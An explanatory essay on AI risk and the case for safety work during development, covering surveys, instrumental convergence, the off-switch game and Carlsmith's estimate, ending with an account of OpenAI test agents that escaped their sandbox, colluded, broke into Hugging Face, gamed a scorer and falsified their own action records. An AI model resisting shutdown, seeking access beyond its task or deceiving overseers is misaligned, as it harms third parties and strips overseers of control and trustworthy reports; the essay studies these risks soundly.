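# Can advanced AI be built without sidelining humanity? The case for safety work during development

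## What would it mean for humanity to be sidelined, and what are the main views?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are trying to build AGI, and researchers have disagreed for decades about what would happen to humanity if someone succeeded. Many of them think AGI can turn out very well for people, but only if people do the safety work, and stay in control, while they are building it. Others think such systems are too dangerous to build at all, and still others expect a good outcome without special effort.

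Definitions of AGI vary enough to matter. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that, given this description, 22.3% of respondents said AGI already exists and 3.9% said nobody can ever build it. The respondents were looking at the same systems, so some of the gap probably comes from how they interpreted "wide range".

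Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Human control means people's lasting ability to set the aims of AI systems, overrule the systems and change the arrangements under which they work. An AI that runs a power grid exactly as its engineers wished, but that nobody can switch off or redirect any more, is aligned but outside human control. A system can also be misaligned but under human control, such as a chatbot that keeps misleading its users but that its maker can still retrain. Safety work addresses both problems through the research, testing, security and rules that keep AI systems doing what people want and correctable when they do not.

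### Four different outcomes

Sidelining here means that humanity loses its influence over its own future, whether or not people survive and prosper. Writers on AI risk often conflate four outcomes that relate to sidelining quite differently.

Extinction, meaning that no people are left, does not require an AI with ambitions of its own. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, counts AI-designed viruses among the ways AI could kill everyone. A human group could also release such a virus. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over the decisions that matter, against people's will, and keep it. People might die in a takeover or live on under it.

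In a third outcome, people survive, perhaps in comfort, but their wishes no longer affect the world's future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how this could happen without any revolt by machines, as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and the state. In the last outcome, a small group of people rules through AI systems that obey its orders.

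The remedies differ, which is why the distinction is worth the trouble. Perfect alignment would prevent a takeover. It would do nothing against rule by a few, and might well make it easier, since rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse. Researchers take this danger seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities, and concentration of power was among the concerns that came up most often. Twenty-five interviews are not a poll, but a larger exercise points the same way. A panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers rated 24 kinds of AI risk, and 23.5% of them put the centralisation of power among their top three, second only to weapons and cyberattacks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030,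 Experts Warn*. (The panel's bar for "catastrophe" was fairly low: losses above 100 billion US dollars were enough.)

### What exactly would people lose?

In a 2024 paper on AI takeover, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguished three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's power to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key part in determining humanity's future.

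Each of these can happen without the others. AI systems that wrecked the world's payment networks and supply chains would incapacitate billions of people without governing anyone. If machines made every large decision for a population, its people would be disenfranchised even if they were rich and free from coercion. Deliberately giving AI the final say for humanity's benefit would also count as disenfranchisement, though people would have consented to it. Rule by a few people fits none of the three, because Bales was asking what AI systems might do to people, and in this case other people hold the power.

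Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, approach the matter from the other end. Most writers, they observe, treat "loss of control" as losing control of the AI, an inability to constrain what it does. They think this misses what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food, and they define control as the ability to set attainable goals, ones that are not a foregone conclusion, and reliably achieve them. On their account anyone in control needs four things:

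- the ability to choose goals and to change them later
- a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening
- enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way
- helpers and subsystems whose own goals fit the main one

Humans can lose control without an AI gaining it. Suppose a city's food supply runs on AI, and officials can no longer make sense of the data on shortages. The sensing part of their control loop has failed, so they have lost control of feeding the city even though no AI system disobeyed them. Conversely, Chin and colleagues argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

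Their definition covers many cases that nobody would call the sidelining of humanity, because, as they acknowledge, AI far below superintelligence can already make people lose control to some degree. The grave cases are distinguished by who loses control and at what level of their goals (Chin and colleagues stress both), and by whether the loss can be undone. The comfortable, disenfranchised population shows why the level matters. Its members set and achieve their everyday goals but cannot change the direction of their society, so they have lost control in the stricter sense given above.

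### How the conditional view took shape

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the core of the worry in a 1960 article on the consequences of automation. He argued that a machine may act too fast for its operators to step in before it has finished, so they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Five years later, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design still better machines, a process now known as recursive self-improvement, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Good also stated an early version of the conditional view, that such a machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

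A research programme came much later, beginning in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought AI researchers from universities and companies together in Puerto Rico. An open letter from the meeting called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable, and Elon Musk gave ten million dollars for grants. At a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California, the participants agreed on 23 principles. One principle is that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI. Another is that systems that improve themselves recursively should face strict safety and control measures. A third, meant to prevent rule by a few, is that developers should build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and not for one state or organisation.

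Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) sorts the debate into three camps. Digital utopians see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expect a good outcome if people let it be free. Techno-skeptics think AGI is so hard to build that worrying about it now is silly. The beneficial-AI movement, Tegmark's own, thinks AGI may well arrive this century and that a good outcome is possible but takes work.

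This division is nearly ten years old and omits several views. None of the three camps fits people who expect AGI soon and want nobody to build superintelligence, although a bill in the US Congress now supports that position. Nor do the camps fit people who expect AGI soon and are relaxed about it because they trust engineers and markets, not because they believe in a cosmic destiny. People who mainly fear the owners of an obedient AI have no obvious place either. Techno-skepticism has also lost support. Only 12.7% of the researchers in the Cybernews survey thought superintelligence might take more than 25 years. Critics who would rather focus on discrimination, privacy and labour rights, whose case Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* takes up, are not necessarily skeptical of the technology.

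### The conditional view and its rivals today

The conditional view holds that the outcome is still open and that what people do during development will largely settle it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) states that "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" and ties the outcome to choices that societies and governments make. In July 2026 more than 1,250 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which says a "dramatically better future" is possible but not guaranteed. In the passages quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, the signatories ask for the option to buy time, and say the world lacks the tools to do so. This is a narrower request than the plea to slow AI down that the article describes. People who hold the conditional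 view can be very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, calls the risk from present models low but puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

A more pessimistic view holds that nobody should build such systems. Its best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies build it with present methods, in which developers train a neural network but cannot inspect what it plans. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people cannot fully control a superintelligence by any method, so it would be dangerous by nature. If he is right, safety work on superintelligence is wasted. If the danger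 comes from present methods, the position is close to a very strict form of the conditional view, in which nobody should build superhuman AI until better methods exist. The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 has elements of both positions. It would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules, and it would ban superintelligence outright.

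Optimism about advanced AI is similarly ambiguous. Some people think advanced AI is good by nature, because greater intelligence brings better values or because digital minds would be worthy heirs. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has spoken along these lines about preparing for humanity's succession by AI. Successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity, so its adherents may call an outcome good that everyone else described here would call a disaster. The more common claim is that AI will be good by default. The investor Marc Andreessen argues that AI is a tool that people build, own and control, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects engineers to make it safe much as they made jet engines safe, by improving the design as they go. This group accepts that companies will test and repair their products. The disagreement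 is over whether that ordinary effort is enough. The record can therefore provide evidence against "good by default", whereas it is hard to think of an observation of today's systems that would change the mind of someone who believes AI is good by nature.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. It announced the latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. The results came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It then removed people invited by mistake,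 which left 1,580.

The most quoted question asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. In 2023 the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People tend to give round numbers, and one variant of the question already had a median of 10% in 2023, which suggests that opinion moved less than the doubling of the median implies.

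Respondents' estimates vary widely. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% from a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, and concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That seems too strong, since half of the respondents put the chance of something like human extinction at 10% or higher.

The available figures for very good outcomes are older. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median respondent gave machines that outperform people at every task a 20% chance of an "extremely good" long-run result and a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" one, such as extinction. In the 2023 edition, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad. Nearly half of these optimists still put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists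 put at least 5% on an extremely good one. Most researchers, then, are not confident of either extreme, which is roughly what one would expect if the outcome were open.

Support for safety research has grown. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a figure of 68% from a separate 2019 survey, and in December 2024, 72% wanted more safety research. Each survey asked about an increase over the current level, which had risen since the previous survey. Wanting more safety research does not necessarily mean wanting a slowdown. When asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 29% the current pace and 34% slower.

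Nonresponse may have biased these numbers, since nine in ten of the people invited did not answer. A commenter under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who do not worry about AI may never have opened the previous edition of the survey, which had a 15% response rate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests the sample may instead lean towards people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Both biases could be present. Staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented as well, since these companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample.

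Wording also affects the answers, in one case by decades. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the gap. Scientific American objected that asking about extinction at all steers the answers. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the survey asked about similar outcomes in four different wordings and got similar answers. That answers the charge that one loaded question produced the result, but it does not show that researchers think much about extinction unprompted. In another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question.

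The survey answers also date from December 2024, so they could not reflect more recent changes in opinion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who used to fear a rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now fear it within a few years, and that some former skeptics now partly agree with them.

The most serious limits for testing the conditional view come from the question's wording. It combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so a respondent who fears a takeover and one who fears a slow loss of influence can both answer 10%. It also doesn't specify whether anyone intervenes, so some respondents may have assumed that governments will step in and others that nobody will. The conditional view is a claim about the difference between those two cases. The audience of a public event at Harvard answered a version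 that included the word "unimpeded" and gave a mean of 50.5%, but its members had chosen to attend an event on AI risk, so we can't tell how much of the difference in answers came from that word.

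## Why would a good outcome depend on safety work done during development?

The argument for the conditional view has six premises. Different authors have defended them over about two decades, and not everyone who accepts the conclusion would word every premise this way.

1. People can build AGI.
2. Its benefits could be very large.
3. Intelligence does not fix goals, so a highly capable system could pursue goals that are bad for people.
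4. Most goals give a capable planner reasons to gain resources and to avoid shutdown.
5. Some of the resulting failures would be impossible to undo.
6. Safety work can change the result, but it takes time.

Few researchers dispute that AGI is feasible, as the Cybernews survey showed. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, argues from the limits of the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, has to fit inside a skull and sends signals at a few hundred metres a second at most. Computers don't share these limits, so human thinking is very unlikely to be the best thinking possible. (This says nothing about how soon anyone will improve on it.)

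Without the premise that AGI could bring benefits, the rest of the list would be an argument for never building it. People were able to build cities and particle accelerators because they can plan, learn and cooperate. Machines that did these things better and more cheaply could be very valuable, though not everyone would necessarily share in the gains.

### Why intelligence would not supply good goals

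The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls one version of the worry the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, and the future of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Carlsmith, who discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees, finds it suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can steer much of AI's development. The comparison gives some reason to expect that more intelligent machines could become powerful, but how they would use that power depends on their goals.

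The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that we shouldn't rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is good and do it. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could in principle combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach could have all of these skills. Carlsmith gives a similar example, which he credits to Russell. If engineers program a machine to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing. Learning what people mean by "good" won't make it start trying to win, or to reduce poverty.

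A moral realist might object that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally, because there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future suffering unless it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays. Bostrom's thesis is about this skill at planning, which he thinks is what matters for predicting what a powerful system would do.

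Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible in principle, not how likely companies are to build a bad one. Carlsmith points out that intelligence and good goals could still be strongly correlated in practice. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. But that was before companies trained large models on human writing, and whether such training instils something like human values is an empirical question. The argument relies on the thesis only to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

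### Why different goals would lead to similar behaviour

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that an AI with a harmless goal may still be harmful, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". These include tendencies to protect their goals from modification, to protect themselves from harm and to acquire resources. Omohundro calls them drives, a word Bostrom thinks is misleading because it suggests an urge that a machine might feel. Bostrom notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because failing to would cause trouble that gets in the way of their other goals.

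Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with different goals tend to have reasons to do some of the same things. If an agent's goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more for that goal if it is still running. It therefore has a reason to prevent shutdown even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent also has a reason to stop anyone from rewriting its goals, because it would then stop working for its present ones. Energy, money and computing power help with nearly any goal, so it has a reason to acquire them too.

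Modest goals don't obviously avoid the problem. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the machine and no other action has a higher expected value, it will keep checking.

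That "if" is one of several important conditions. Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to gain resources, or with equally powerful rivals, may do better not to pursue them. An agent might also change its own goals to make its promises credible to others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that not every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. Even an AI with a reason to do so may have stronger reasons not to, such as the risk of getting caught. So the premise is best read as describing a tendency that good design might counteract.

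This pressure makes testing harder. An agent that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi may promote human welfare for as long as that is the best way to get more decimals. Bostrom argues that its behaviour would change as soon as harming people worked better. So good behaviour in a laboratory, where people can easily correct the system, is weak evidence of how it would behave anywhere else.

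### What the premises support

Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI is better compared to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory than to a plane crash. The harm from a crash is terrible but limited, whereas an escaped virus gets harder to contain as it spreads. An AI might also plan against the people trying to contain it. Some failures could therefore be permanent, but that has to be argued case by case. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a severe disaster, from which people recover, from the permanent loss of humanity's influence or of its capacity to rebuild. They insist that evidence for one step towards such a loss is not evidence for the rest. People live in many places and adapt, so even a global disaster need not be permanent.

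The last premise, that safety work can change the result, is partly a bet. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this premise for superhuman AI built with current methods.

If all six premises are true, three conclusions of very different strength might seem to follow. The easiest to defend is that safety work raises the odds of a good outcome, since this requires only that a bad outcome be a real possibility and that the work make it somewhat less likely.

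Another claim is that safety work is necessary, which is what "only if" means in the conditional view. Taken literally, this goes beyond the premises. Orthogonality allows that a company that did nothing about safety might happen to produce a benign system. Ruling that out would require a further premise, that nearly all systems built without safety work turn out badly. It is more plausible that nobody could reasonably count on a good outcome without the work, and this is the sense of "necessary" most people care about. Looking before crossing a motorway is necessary in this sense, even though someone who crosses blindfolded may reach the other side.

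Safety work during development doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A perfectly obedient AI could serve a small group of rulers, and people could gradually lose their influence to systems that never disobey. One careful company also can't make another company's system safe.

### Russell's proposal and the off-switch game

If the danger comes from machines that pursue a fixed goal and resist correction, engineers could try to build machines without a fixed goal. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* proposes three principles for doing so: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

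In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, analysed how this uncertainty would affect a machine's incentives. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot doesn't know U but has beliefs about it. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

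Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot instead waits for a human who knows the true value, she allows the action when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −20. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, which is 6 more than the next best option, switching off.

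In general, with a rational human, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the expected value given the robot's beliefs. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision carries information about the very thing it is trying to maximise. Lightning that knocked out the robot at random would carry no such information, and the robot would have good reason to guard against it.

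Real humans make mistakes. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with the same probability whether the action is good or bad, which is a cruder assumption than the paper's own model. The table gives the value of waiting, both for the robot just described and for one that is certain the action is worth +10.

| How often the human errs | Value of waiting if the robot is 60% sure the action is good | Value of waiting if the robot is certain it is good |
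|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 10 |
| 10% of the time | 4.6 | 9 |
| 30% of the time | 1.8 | 7 |
| 50% of the time | −1 | 5 |
| *Best alternative* | *0 (switch off)* | *10 (act at once)* |

The uncertain robot does best to wait for the human unless she errs more than about 43% of the time, in which case it does best to switch itself off. The certain robot gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect human, and if she makes any errors at all, it does better by its own estimate to bypass her. If the true odds are still 0.6 and 0.4, the certain robot expects +10 from acting when the real average is −2, whereas waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time would yield an average of 4.6. Even without complete certainty, a robot that is more than about 95% confident will act without waiting for that same human.

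Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the trade-off more generally for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ is the rate at which the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more incentive to wait when it is more uncertain and when the human has better judgement. But sometimes the robot should not wait. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

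Other researchers have extended the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human's messages about her preferences. It starts from the same weakness, that a robot has less reason to defer when it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational.

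Making machines very uncertain is not a solution, because it makes them less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Oversight may therefore be harder to secure for systems that make complicated decisions. They also point out that their game has a single round in which the off switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other ways to learn might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide for itself.

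A bigger gap between the game and practice is that the game starts with a robot whose objective is already to maximise value for the human. Carlsmith describes today's machine learning as a search for systems that perform well by some external measure, in which developers don't directly control the objectives of the systems they find. Nobody can yet program Russell's principles directly into such a system. The game does show that resistance to shutdown is not inevitable, which matters for the premise about instrumental reasons. But to benefit from this, engineers must do the safety work of getting both the objective and the level of uncertainty right before the machine can act without them.

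### Carlsmith's estimate

In April 2021, Carlsmith used a related argument to estimate the chance that advanced AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as research, hacking or political strategy, and that also make plans and understand how power would affect those plans. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true. The last column shows the result if safety work halves the third probability, from 40% to 20%.

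| Premise | Probability | Running product | Running product if the third number is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 10.4% |
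| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

The total was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising it to above 10%, without new figures for the separate premises.

Alignment research acts mainly on the third number. Halving that number would halve the total, as would halving any of the others. Better testing and deployment rules affect the fourth number, while security and emergency planning affect the fifth. If alignment research halved the third number and security work halved the fifth, the total would fall to about 1.3%. These calculations assume that the other factors don't change. They might, because companies that trust their systems more may give them more power,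 and any remaining failures would then do more damage.

Carlsmith's 40% is his estimate of the risk with safety work taking place. He expected testing to expose many problems before release and researchers to make progress over the decades. His numbers therefore support the conclusion that safety work raises the odds of a good outcome, but they can't show that it is necessary, because they don't include an estimate of the risk without it.

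Carlsmith advises holding the numbers "very lightly". With low and high guesses for each premise, the overall probability ranges from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He worries that most of the people he talks to about AI already fear it. Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can also bias the result downwards, because people hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability. He checked for this by reducing the argument to three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

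The estimate also leaves out much of this debate. It covers only AI systems that seek power against people's intentions, which excludes rule by a few people with obedient machines. It also depends on its end date. For a reader who regards the first two premises as settled, the remaining four multiply to about 10%, even with the 2021 numbers.

### Why the timing matters

Safety research may need to begin long before AGI exists, because the hardest questions might take decades to answer. Russell and Tegmark (2015) made this point in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*. They were replying to Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, who had dismissed research on long-term AI safety as unnecessary because superhuman AI was "a long, long way off". If the questions do take decades, the distance to AGI is no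 reason to wait. Suppose a reliable method of alignment takes fifteen years to find and the machines that need it arrive in ten. The method would come five years late if work started today, and fifteen years late if work started when the machines arrived. Russell and Tegmark added that their aim was to keep AI research going, since failures of control might damage public confidence and slow it down.

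Researchers who start early may prepare for machines that nobody ends up building. Some problems also can't be studied until there are systems that have them. Carlsmith notes that the most worrying behaviour, acting well in tests while planning to seek power later, requires a system with a fairly good model of itself, its testers and the difference between a test and the real world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this awareness as a separate precondition. Older and simpler systems lacked it, so they couldn't have shown the problem.

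Once a system becomes much more capable, correcting it may be too hard. Bostrom argues that an agent with settled goals has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them, and that its ability to do so grows with its capabilities. So much of the work is best done while systems are sophisticated enough to show the problem but still weak enough for people to fix it. This is the main reason to insist on safety work during development. Carlsmith warns that this period could be short or might not occur at all, because a system that understands enough to see the benefits of power may also understand enough to avoid getting caught.

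Nor will capabilities necessarily wait for safety. Developers can train and sell a larger model without understanding how it works inside, so slow progress in understanding models does not hold back the models themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can reliably control as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

If capability grows faster than control, the gap between them widens, though nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. A widening gap doesn't prove danger, because existing safeguards may have margin to spare, and a constant gap could already be unsafe. People can increase the margin available when the most capable systems arrive, either by starting safety work sooner or by building those systems later.

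### Could people repair AI after release, as they do other technologies?

The history of technology suggests a strong objection to this argument. Engineers made aircraft safer by building planes, learning why some crashed and improving the next ones, rather than by solving aviation safety in advance. Email, cars and reactors have similar histories. Real failures showed engineers which problems mattered, and probably no one could have listed those problems beforehand.

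Companies don't have to be virtuous to work on safety. Unsafe products are often bad products, and no executive wants to die in a catastrophe their own company caused. Carlsmith himself makes much of this case. People wouldn't fly if planes crashed all the time, and few would buy household robots that kept killing cats. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Carlsmith also quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem with AI goals well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have time to work on solutions, and would presumably stop building systems that kept failing in the same alarming way.

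Repair of this kind requires failures that people can survive and notice. In aviation, a crash killed the people on board, but nobody could overlook it and everyone else was free to investigate. If an AI failure permanently disempowered humanity, no one would be in a position to apply the lesson. People have to make far fewer safety errors with technologies that threaten everyone, and Carlsmith finds the record of high-security biological laboratories and nuclear weapons facilities "very far from comforting".

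Attempts to fix a failure can also hide it. Penalising a system whenever someone catches it lying may train it not to lie, or it may train it to tell only the lies that nobody catches. Carlsmith cites an example from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Organisms soon evolved that stopped replicating in the test environment and resumed outside it. When Ofria randomised the test conditions to make them harder to detect, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up replication, so they passed the test often enough for replication to keep accelerating. The organisms needed no cunning to do this, because selecting on test results was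 enough to produce organisms that passed the tests.

The same effect could make the warnings Garfinkel expects stop as systems improve, and people might mistake their absence for success. Even a clear warning doesn't guarantee a response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus by the 1980s, but emissions are still a problem. Carlsmith admits the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate and easier to trace to its source.

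Learning from failure is still useful while systems are too weak to do permanent damage. Releasing such systems under close observation is one of the best ways to find out what goes wrong, and supporters of the conditional view can count it as safety work. The disagreement is about whether learning from failure still works for systems that could cause irreversible harm or reliably pass tests they should fail.

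Carlsmith already gives repair a good deal of credit. If alignment proves hard and there are strong incentives to build the systems anyway, he gives a 74% chance that power-seeking either never causes a trillion dollars of damage or stops short of permanent disempowerment, partly because he expects people to respond to warnings. Someone with more faith in repair might raise that to 95%. With Carlsmith's other numbers unchanged, the chance of catastrophe by 2070 would then be about 1%.

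## What do today's systems show about whether safety work is needed and whether it works?

For a long time, the evidence for the premises about goals and power came mostly from thought experiments and small laboratory examples. That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls on them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is a model that works through a task on a computer by itself, over many steps.)

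### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of what followed came from a research model that the company never meant to release.

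On 8 July, some stuck agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal server. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI studying these messages and the agents' transcripts. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

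The agents wanted a passing score. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so the agents looked for other routes mostly when tasks were hopeless. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they had read ExploitGym's published description and expected the scorer to reject answers that came from cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test never checked for cheating, so the agents gained nothing by continuing after the first evening, when they could already have handed in their answers.

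Many of the agents recognised in their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and carried on for the sake of a solution. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never found the board, so this figure does not measure how often a typical agent would join such an attack. It does suggest that very little held an agent back once it had found the others.

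### How this compares with the theory

Bostrom and Omohundro predicted that systems with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and freedom from interference. The July agents had many different tasks, and nobody had asked them to collect login credentials or administrator rights, but they collected and shared both. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and instead looked for access and information that might be useful to the group.

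The agents also tried to interfere with oversight. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials. In these cases, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

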